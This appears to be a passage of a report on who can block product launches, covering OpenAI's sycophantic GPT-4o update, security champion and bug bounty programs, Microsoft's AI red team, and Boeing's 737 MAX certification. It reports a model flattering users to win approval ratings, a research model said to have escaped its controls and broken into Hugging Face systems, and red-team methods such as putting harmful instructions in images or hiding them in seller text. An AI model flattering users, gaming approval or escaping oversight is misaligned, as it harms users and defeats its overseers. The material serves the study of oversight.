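OpenAI had warnings about this type of harm and staff who knew about it, but the people who designed the launch tests had not used that knowledge. The company's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had tested an earlier model around 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal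 thoughts and had sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders also received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

### The decision to launch

The test numbers were favorable, but some OpenAI staff were uneasy about the update. In its May post-mortem, the company said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

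The A/B test results deserved less trust than they got, because the test shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well because of that flaw. Littlewood and colleagues' work on software faults explains why a second check with the same weakness as the first adds little. The expert testers relied on conversation and judgment instead, and they noticed what the ratings had not shown.

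OpenAI also had a commercial reason to believe the numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and the return rate does not distinguish between these reasons.

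According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Times account is less favorable to the company. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if staff used the word "sycophancy" in the channel and wrote something vaguer in their test reports. OpenAI says that its staff had been discussing the risk "for a while".

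On either account, OpenAI missed how sycophantic the model was because it had no test for this, and it overrode its testers' warning that something was wrong with the model's behavior. If the Times' sources are right, the warning was quite specific, so the lack of a test is less of an excuse.

A sycophancy score would probably have helped the testers' case, since executives could then have compared one number with another, but it might not have been enough to persuade them. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March that staff called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI's leaders knew about the problem by then, but the company kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

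GG's return also makes it hard to say how much harm the April update did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, so it cannot account for a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer.

### Whether an outside evaluator would have caught it

Users complained almost as soon as they had the update, but this doesn't show that outside evaluators would have found the fault easily. The people in the A/B test were also outsiders, and they liked the update. OpenAI studied their reactions through combined ratings and usage figures, while the public could post the strangest answers for everyone to see. Far more people were also using the update than a hired evaluator with a dozen staff could assign to test it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly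 users, so if only one in 100,000 had complained, there would have been 5,000 complaints.

Suitable tests already existed, which is better evidence that an evaluator could have helped. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had started developing its own but had not finished it. An outside evaluator who ran a test like Anthropic's on HH would quite likely have found the problem and, unlike the Model Behavior team, could have measured it.

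An evaluator would first have needed access to the model, though. OpenAI used external red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. It expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not even announce it in advance, so it would have had little reason to invite anyone in. (In November 2026 it began a pilot of embedded assessments by four outside groups, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes their access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.)

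Even with access, an outside evaluator could not have stopped the launch on its own. It could have warned OpenAI privately, as OpenAI's own testers did, or published its results if its contract allowed. Publication might have worked, since public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days, while private doubts among its staff had not delayed the launch. This is an argument for giving both internal and external testers the right to publish.

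The case for internal testing is stronger than the outcome suggests. OpenAI's own staff noticed the problem before the public did, by talking to the model, without a special test. OpenAI's May post-mortem is also the best public evidence about the company's checks. An outside evaluator could have shown that the model was sycophantic, but would probably never have learned that OpenAI had overruled its testers. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, compared the post-mortem to a good report on a service outage.

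Willison called the April post-mortem "relatively thin", and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin". In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. Outside criticism may therefore have contributed to the fuller account three days later. That account is good evidence of what OpenAI tested, but its gaps make it weaker evidence of why OpenAI launched the update. OpenAI mentioned patterns of use only in general terms, and readers learned about the daily return rate from the Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI also described the version it restored as "more balanced", which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark about the last couple of updates.

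### Who can block a launch

After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to approve each model's behavior explicitly, add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would first release some updates to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

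These promises address the mistakes OpenAI made in April. If OpenAI had followed them then, the testers' unease alone could have been enough to hold back HH. But although OpenAI committed to blocking launches over such concerns, it did not give the Model Behavior team, or anyone else who tests models, the right to block one.

The commercial pressure also returned. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less. Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The Times report does not show that OpenAI weakened a safety test to reach this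 goal, but testers who objected to a popular update would again have been arguing against a growth target.

OpenAI's newer rules came after one of its research models escaped its controls during an internal test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out three stages for a frontier model: research in isolation, use by staff, and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rules, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

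OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. These could shift the burden of proof. In April 2025, the testers needed a convincing reason to stop the launch. Under a safety case, the people who wanted to launch would have had to explain why they believed the model was not sycophantic, and would have discovered that they had no test to cite. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, concerns training runs and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so a routine change to a chatbot's personality might never require one.

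Neither the reviews nor the safety cases appear to give testers a veto. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which covers severe risks, the group only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership "can approve or reject" them. That may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It is also unclear how strong the central team behind the framework still is. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

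OpenAI has since held back a model over its behavior. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The concerns included whether the model stayed within the limits users had authorized and how it reported back to them. These are much closer to the faults of April 2025 than to bioweapons or cyberattacks. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He added that outsiders need a way to determine how OpenAI makes such decisions and should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

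## Security champions and bug bounties: decentralized security programs

Long before they released chatbots, software companies had more launches than their reviewers could handle. Many came to divide security work among three groups: product teams do most of the routine work, a small central team sets the rules and handles difficult cases, and outsiders attack the finished product. Microsoft was an early example. In 2004 it made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory, requiring product teams to complete steps such as security training, threat modelling and a final security review before they could ship. It now divides the testing of its AI products in a similar way.

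### Too few specialists to review every change

The fullest figures come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running survey of companies' software security programs. The *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), published by the security firm Black Duck, covers 130 companies with about 270,000 developers. The median company had 1.38 central security specialists for every 100 developers. InformIT reported a similarly low ratio from an early round of 26 companies, whose central security teams were about 1% of the size of their development staff.

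Suppose each of those 72 developers changes the code three times a week. The specialist then has 216 changes to review, which leaves 11 minutes for each in a 40-hour week and no time for anything else. AI coding tools probably make this worse, since they let developers produce more code. Jason Schmitt, Black Duck's chief executive, also warned when Black Duck (2026) released the latest edition that AI-written code can look polished and still conceal serious flaws. (His company sells tools for finding them.)

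More specialists would not entirely solve the problem. Black Duck, which promotes champion programs, argues that even a central team that could assign someone to every project would lack "local knowledge" of each application. A specialist visiting the retailer's chatbot team would have to ask the developers which databases the chatbot reads and which parts of its code were written in a hurry.

### How a typical program works

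At the retailer, the central team would first write security standards and choose tools that every product team must use. It would then recruit a security champion in each team. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, says the champion may be a developer, a tester or a product manager, and should get extra training, regular briefings and a set number of hours a week for security.

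While the chatbot is still being designed, the champion leads the team through threat modelling. The team works out who might attack the feature, what they would gain and how they would get in, often starting from a diagram of where data enters and leaves. OWASP's *Waypoints and Pitfalls for R&D Organizations* describes a company whose champions at first only drew these diagrams and marked which data was sensitive, because the company wanted a rough picture of all its products before a detailed one of any. Even a rough diagram would show that the retailer's chatbot reads product descriptions written by outside sellers, and somebody might then ask what happens if a dishonest seller hides instructions in one.

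As the developers write code, automated tools scan it for known kinds of flaw, and the champion helps colleagues deal with the warnings. Riskier changes, such as letting the chatbot charge a saved card, go to the central team. *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions*, by the industry group SAFECode, describes a company that required more testing for software with a higher risk rating. One team had been scanning its software once, at the very end, and passing. After a champion joined, the team realized that one scan was not enough, and the champion assessed the risks and helped it choose better components.

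The company may then hire penetration testers to try to break into its systems. It may also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Payments usually rise with severity. In an example from Black Duck's 2023 report, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the company's machines earns $10,000, and a less severe one earns $750.

Few companies do all of this. Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* gives results for the 121 companies in the survey's fifteenth edition:

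| Part of the program | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Security checkpoints during development | 90% |
| Automated code review | 88% |
| Outside penetration testers | 86% |
| Written security standards | 69% |
| Security champions | 55% |
| Ranking of applications by risk | 45% |
| Bug bounty | 26% |

The shares are probably lower for software companies in general, because every company surveyed has a central security team and chose to be assessed. The share of companies with a champion in every team is also much lower than 55%. The median company in the 2023 edition had 1.74 champions per 100 developers. If its teams had eight people each, about one team in seven would have a champion.

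Companies can also have security checkpoints without enforcing them. Weir, Migues and Williams analyzed BSIMM assessments from 2015 to 2020 in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility* and found that 88% of companies had identified checkpoints, while 43% enforced them and tracked exceptions. Where checks weren't enforced, a product team could presumably fail one and ship anyway, overriding the finding. Black Duck reported in 2023 that enforcement was growing as companies automated it. It is harder for a product team to get a known flaw past an automated release check than past a colleague.

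The champion is that colleague, and so has very little independence. The champion works for the same manager as the rest of the team and shares its deadline. Time for security work can also be hard to get. In OWASP's *Security Champions*, the founder of a program at a company with more than 15 development teams recalls that time and budget were the biggest early concerns, because it was hard to persuade management to invest. A link to the central team helps because the champion can go there with a problem that the manager would rather ignore, but the champion still has to notice the problem and be willing to escalate it. Meta's questionnaire has the same weakness, though a trained champion should notice more than a colleague filling in a form.

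### The evidence that champions work

Companies with champions do more security work, but it is not clear that the champions are the reason. A company's BSIMM score is the number of security activities it carries out, from a list of 126 in the 2023 edition. Assessors decide which activities to credit after interviewing the company's staff. In one passage of that edition, Black Duck reported that 88% of the highest-scoring group had a champions program, compared with 38% of the lowest. (Another passage puts the lowest group's share at 20%, without explaining the difference.)

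Older security programs score higher and are more likely to have champions. Among 49 companies that assessors visited at least twice, the number that were creating or expanding a champions program rose from 13 to 37 between the first and second visits, which were almost three years apart on average. Scores rose by 40% over the same period. Champions may have caused part of that increase, or companies may add champions once the rest of the program is in place. Black Duck says it does not have enough data to separate cause from effect. Running a champions program is also one of the scored activities, so it raises the score slightly even if the champions achieve nothing.

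People who repeat the result often leave out the caution. Synopsys, which published the survey before Black Duck did, wrote that the decision to run a champions program has a "measurable impact". ITPro's *Agile development has a security problem* quotes an industry source who regards the benefits as confirmed because "teams with security champions score 25% higher". But BSIMM scores companies, not teams, and it doesn't count flaws.

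Weir and his co-authors had better data, from 322 assessments of 211 companies over 12 years. They compared the number of activities that a company's central security team carried out with the combined number of central specialists and champions, on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.69, higher than the 0.56 for central specialists alone, and they recommend building up champions as far as possible. The relationship explains about 48% of the variation (the square of the correlation), not the 69% they report.

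Another result from Weir and colleagues fits the recommendation poorly. If having enough security people were what mattered, companies with more developers per specialist or champion should do worse, but they did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.25. The number of developers also correlated with activity, at 0.49, so part of the main finding may be that large companies have more champions and more formal security activities. Weir and colleagues had not predicted the main correlation before they looked at the data, which is another reason to want a second study. The median company had no champions program, and several companies abandoned theirs between assessments.

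Interviews and case studies explain the security champion role better than they measure its effect. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (2021), a peer-reviewed case study of teams that release software in short cycles, says security work is lacking because teams do not prioritize it or do not see its relevance to their project. It argues that every team needs someone to turn to for help when things get difficult, and proposes ways to establish and maintain the role.

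Most studies that count flaws or breaches are not about security champions. CyberScoop's *Organizations can substantially lower vulnerabilities with secure-by-design practices, report finds* reports that Secure Code Warrior examined nine years of data from 600 customers and found that large organizations that trained their developers could cut the flaws they introduced by more than half. Secure Code Warrior sells that training, and companies that buy it may also be improving their security in other ways. *Infiltrating Security into Development*, by Weir, Migues and colleagues, cites work on 2,386 healthcare organizations in which those that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures than those that invested afterwards. This is also a correlation, and it covers all kinds of security spending.

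A large company could test whether security champions reduce flaws by assigning champions to a randomly chosen half of its teams and having penetration testers who don't know which teams have champions count the flaws in each half. None of these studies ran such an experiment.

### What outsiders find after internal testing

The evidence on bug bounties is better, because some projects keep a single record of the flaws that insiders and outsiders find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) studied the records of two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Outsiders filed 48% of Chromium's valid security reports between 2008 and 2022 (12,221 of 25,358) and 30% of Firefox's between 2012 and 2022 (1,837 of 6,066).

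The companies' checks before release had missed many of these flaws. Among outsiders' reports on Chromium, 79% concerned stable versions, the ones that ordinary people use, compared with 50% of insiders' reports. These figures show that a well-funded security team still leaves many flaws for others to find. They don't measure the share of flaws that internal testing missed, because they include duplicates and Google's own staff might have found some of the flaws a month later.

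The two groups also found different kinds of flaws. Insiders working on Chromium most often reported code that reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it. In both browsers, the flaws reported by the two groups differed significantly in severity, the part of the browser affected and the programming language involved. Littlewood and colleagues found the same advantage in using groups that catch different flaws when they combined checkers and testers in the railway experiment. The number of outsiders also helps. Chromium had 1,297 different outsiders reporting flaws in its stable versions, while the median central security team in BSIMM's 2023 edition had between eight and nine people.

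The records also allow something close to the capture-recapture test, because two people sometimes report the same flaw independently. This happened to 8.6% of the flaws in stable versions of Chromium and 9.3% of those in stable Firefox. The overlap is low partly because engineers fixed some flaws before a second person could find them, so it is weaker evidence than usual that most flaws are still undiscovered. Engineers took 81 days on average to fix a flaw in stable Chromium, but they fixed a fifth of all flaws within five days. Most repeat discoveries came soon after the first report, though some came much later. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and that others may stay hidden for a long time.

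Attackers and bounty hunters look for somewhat different flaws. The study identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium, all in stable versions, and 18 in Firefox. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that outsiders rarely reported on. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a bounty program can pay for many valid reports and still leave the riskiest areas poorly covered.

Bounties are also much better at finding flaws after release than before it. Only 198 outsiders reported flaws in Chromium's development versions, about a seventh as many as for the stable ones. Atefi and colleagues suggest that companies encourage more testing of development versions. Browsers are also unusually well suited to bounties, because anyone can download Chromium or Firefox, read the source code and test it. An outsider who examines the retailer's chatbot sees only its answers, and would have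 to guess which catalogue or model produced a bad one.

### Microsoft's AI red team

Microsoft set up a dedicated AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or roughly 20 a year. The red team looks for risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Other teams at Microsoft run the standard safety benchmarks, and its Office of Responsible AI helps define which content counts as harmful.

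The red team is a central internal team with no launch of its own to protect, and the people who know the code make the repairs. In one operation, it examined an AI application that processes videos and found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network. A conventional security program would have handled the flaw the same way.

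Several of the paper's lessons are about where to look for risks. The red team starts from the harm a product could do and works back to how it might happen, because the same model poses far more danger when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with creative writing. It tests whole products, since an attack often combines weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the software around it. Simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. For example, one model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers put the instructions in an image. Knowing the system also saves effort, because a small model that cannot read encoded text does not need to be tested for instructions hidden in it.

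The volume of work forced the team to automate, so it built PyRIT, a tool that generates test prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI models can judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team had to bring in specialists. Language also limits coverage. The team tested one family of models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team doesn't know how far this holds for languages with less training data.

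Microsoft's own staff wrote the paper and chose which cases to describe. They do not report how many flaws the red team found, how many the product teams fixed, or whether the red team could delay a launch. This information would show whether Microsoft acted on its red team's findings more than OpenAI did on its expert testers' doubts. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed recent cases of AI red teaming and found no settled definition of the term. They accept that companies may use the method effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

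The count of operations also ends in October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues were already concerned that agents' access to other software gives attackers more targets, and agents such as Meta's Muse have since become publicly available. Security programs have been adjusting. Black Duck's 2026 edition found that AI was the largest influence on security priorities for the first time, and that the use of risk rankings to decide where AI-generated code is safe to deploy had increased by 12%.

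### Where AI harms differ from security flaws

The whole arrangement, from the champion to the bounty, works because people can pass a security flaw from one to another. The finder describes the steps, someone else repeats them, both can more or less agree on how bad the result is, and the flaw goes to the team that owns the code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to rank by severity. Harmful content from an AI model often is not. A tester who gets a harmful answer may not know how likely it is to recur, why the model gave it, or whether others would consider it harmful. AI harms differ a good deal among themselves in this respect:

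| Problem | Can someone else reproduce it? | Do people agree how serious it is? | Who has to fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated component in a video tool | Yes | Mostly | The product team |
| Chatbot recommends an unsafe car seat | Often, after repeated questions | Mostly, if the seat fails a safety standard | The chatbot team, the catalogue team or the model's supplier |
| Image generator favors one gender for some jobs | Only across many images | No | The product team or the model's developer |
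| Users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Only over weeks, if at all | No | Often nobody |

The car seat comes closest to a security flaw, but it is still harder to handle because the fault appears only some of the time. Suppose the chatbot recommends the seat in 1% of conversations about car seats. A tester who asks 50 times has a roughly 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of seeing it happen. If the team then changes something and the tester asks another 50 times without seeing the seat, that is weak evidence that the change worked, because there was about a 60% chance of not seeing it even without the change. The tester would need to ask about 300 times for a 95% chance of catching the fault. Automated testing makes this practical, and with enough of it the retailer could treat the car seat much like any other bug.

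Bias is harder because a set of outputs can be biased even when every output is acceptable on its own. Microsoft's red team tested an image generator with prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Any fault would be in the proportions, and people disagree about what those should be. Some would want half the secretaries to be men, and others would want the pictures to match the actual workforce. A bounty program could hardly set a price for such a report until the company had settled that question. The bias may also come from training data that another company collected. The product team can then adjust the prompts or filter the results, but it can't remove the bias from the model.

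Emotional dependence develops over many conversations, each of which may look harmless. Microsoft's testers have role-played long conversations as people who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. They also worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the answers, which were unfinished when the paper came out. Role-play can reveal a dangerous answer to someone in distress, but it can't show how months of daily use affect a lonely person. Users who depend on a chatbot are also unlikely to report a problem, since they may be very happy with it. Penetration tests and bounties are mostly designed to find what an attacker could do, but emotional dependence involves no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it, yet most AI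 safety research assumes a hostile user.

The commercial incentives differ as well. A security flaw in the retailer's payment system brings in no money, so the product team has little reason to defend it except the time a fix would take. A chatbot that makes people dependent may raise the daily return rate, a measure OpenAI partly relied on when it decided to launch its flattering update. A champion in that product team would have to convince the people who decide the champion's next promotion that the behavior raising the return rate is a fault. For harms of this kind, someone outside the team needs to decide what counts as a fault and whether it should stop a launch.

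## Boeing: company engineers who certify for the regulator

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the final decision on what counts as a fault, and manufacturers may not sell a new airliner for use in the United States until the agency has certified it. But the FAA lets the manufacturers' employees do most of the certifying on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority when the company was developing the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software played a critical part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

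The fullest account of what went wrong is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and it severely criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. Both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee thought that made matters worse, because two planes of a model that met the rules had crashed within five months.

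### How delegated certification works

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve a design and an airworthiness certificate to confirm that an individual plane is safe to operate. To get a design approved, the manufacturer must show through tests and analyses that the design complies with the regulations. Under delegated certification, an employee of the manufacturer can then make the official finding that it does. For example, a Boeing engineer might review Boeing's safety analysis of a flight control and accept it on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these engineers, but the law requires them to act independently of the company while they do the FAA's work.

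The case for delegation is much like the case for security champions. The people who know an aircraft best work for its manufacturer, and the regulator has too few specialists to repeat their work. When Boeing was certifying the MAX, the FAA office overseeing the company had 42 to 45 staff for five families of airliner. About 24 were engineers, so each would have had to oversee more than 60 deputized employees as well as do certification work. The FAA has delegated for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do it too. In principle, the FAA delegates routine, low-risk approvals and keeps anything new or critical to safety.

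Delegation also has a respectable record. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that manufacturers have routinely handled more than 90% of the certification work on large airliners for several decades. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. Many other things made flying safer, but anyone who blames the MAX crashes on delegation itself has to explain why delegation had worked well for so long.

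Part of the answer may be that the arrangement had changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under a program it created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, it authorized whole companies instead. Boeing then appointed and managed the engineers itself, and its managers and advisers passed the engineers' questions on to the FAA. This spared the agency many inquiries, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that it also kept the engineers from raising concerns freely.

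### What Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and their position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to compensate. When a sensor showed that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single faulty sensor could force down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

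Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct such a malfunction. FAA guidance allows four seconds for this. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot who faced the malfunction in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its deputized engineers knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though the rules at the time did not require them to.

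Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train for the new one in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option on 191 more. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An engineer deputized to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

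The engineers noticed the weaknesses that later proved fatal. In 2015 a deputized engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let the software move the stabilizer further at low speeds, but the company did not redo its analysis of what would happen if a part failed. In June, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a deputized engineer raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted it. Another engineer asked whether it was a safety problem that MCAS could activate repeatedly. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight the software and end up with the plane badly out of trim, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

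Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA officials who gave permission didn't know about the redesign. Even Boeing's chief project engineer, who had approved it, later said he had been unaware of the simulator result, the reliance on a single sensor, and the possibility of repeated activation.

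Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it had assigned the company 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, including safety documents about MCAS that the FAA had originally kept for itself. The agency certified the design in March 2017.

An alert that told pilots when the two sensors disagreed could also have limited the danger, and every MAX was supposed to have one. By August 2017 Boeing knew that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the planes because of a software error that its testing had missed two years earlier. Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to fix the error, and a deputized engineer consented. It kept delivering planes without telling the FAA or the airlines about the problem.

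In October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave false readings. On the first flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. The next day, a different crew flew the plane without such help. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157.

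### What the deputized engineers reported about pressure

Boeing surveyed its deputized engineers in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Boeing or the FAA has surveyed them several times since.

| Year | Who ran the survey | Reported pressure, interference or lack of independence | Feared consequences or retaliation for reporting it |
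|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 44% | 37% |
| 2021 | The FAA | 35% | No figure |
| 2022 | An outside specialist hired by Boeing | 14% | 24% |

The 2019 figures come from Gates, in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*. Aviation Week reports the interference figure from the same survey as 40%. Boeing sent the survey to about 1,000 people, and 60% replied, or roughly 600.

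The FAA's survey was far smaller. CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern* reports that the agency questioned 32 of about 1,400 deputized employees, so 35% means about 11 people. Even if the FAA had picked the 32 at random, the true share could still have been from about 20% to 52%. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* adds that it was unclear how representative the 32 employees were.

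The individual answers are more useful than the percentage. One employee said they had to explain to a manager why they had refused to approve something, and that the company then looked for another engineer who would approve it. This would get around an honest tester without anyone threatening or punishing them. Another employee said that design engineers applied pressure "all the time".

The 2022 survey went to just over 1,000 people, and 71% answered. When asked how interference had changed, 49% said it had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had become worse. The 45% is hard to interpret because it could include both engineers who had never faced interference and those who still faced a lot of it.

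The fall from 44% to 14% is large, and I would not expect a change of wording to account for all of it.

But Boeing ran the earlier survey itself, while Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, ran the later one with questions that the FAA had helped write. People who feared retaliation may also have been less willing to answer. The workforce had also changed. According to Gates, the FAA complained in 2021 that experienced engineers had left during the pandemic and that Boeing was replacing them with younger people who lacked the expertise. New engineers would have had less time to encounter interference and might be slower to recognize it.

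Soltes said that about 20% of employees report fearing retaliation in similar surveys of large multinationals, and that the Boeing engineers who perceived interference mostly cited old examples. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called the 24% "a terrible result". Dostert's standard seems the better one. An ordinary company can tolerate some employees being afraid to complain, but these employees were acting on the regulator's behalf.

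### Changing who the engineers report to

The FAA had tried to protect the engineers' independence before the crashes. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company. The restriction apparently did little to protect the engineers below them, since that same year 39% of the deputized engineers reported undue pressure and colleagues dismissed the warning about faulty sensors.

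The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 went further by limiting the FAA's power to delegate work on safety-critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. Assumptions of this kind were where the reasoning about MCAS failed. The act also requires the FAA to assign advisers to the deputized employees. Boeing's head of certification told Aviation Week that every one of these employees now had a named contact at the agency, which restores a connection the FAA had given up in 2009.

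In 2019 Boeing decided that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, and set up an online portal for reporting safety concerns confidentially. In 2021 it separated the administration of its certification unit from the design engineers and the business units. It later put employees who do a lot of certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience, and appointed an ombudsperson to advise them. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority in 2022 for three years instead of the usual five, and asked for evidence that the engineers were free from interference.

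Congress had also ordered an independent review, which was published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in Boeing's decisions about engineers' salaries and who would be furloughed first.

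As a condition of access, the panel's members signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA that barred them from publishing proprietary information and from using assistants to go through the documents. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel still published 27 findings and 53 recommendations, but readers cannot check much of its evidence. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

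### Boeing's authority in 2025 and 2026

Boeing kept its general authority to certify for the FAA but lost the right to issue final airworthiness certificates for two of its airliners. The FAA took over this work for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after problems with production quality.

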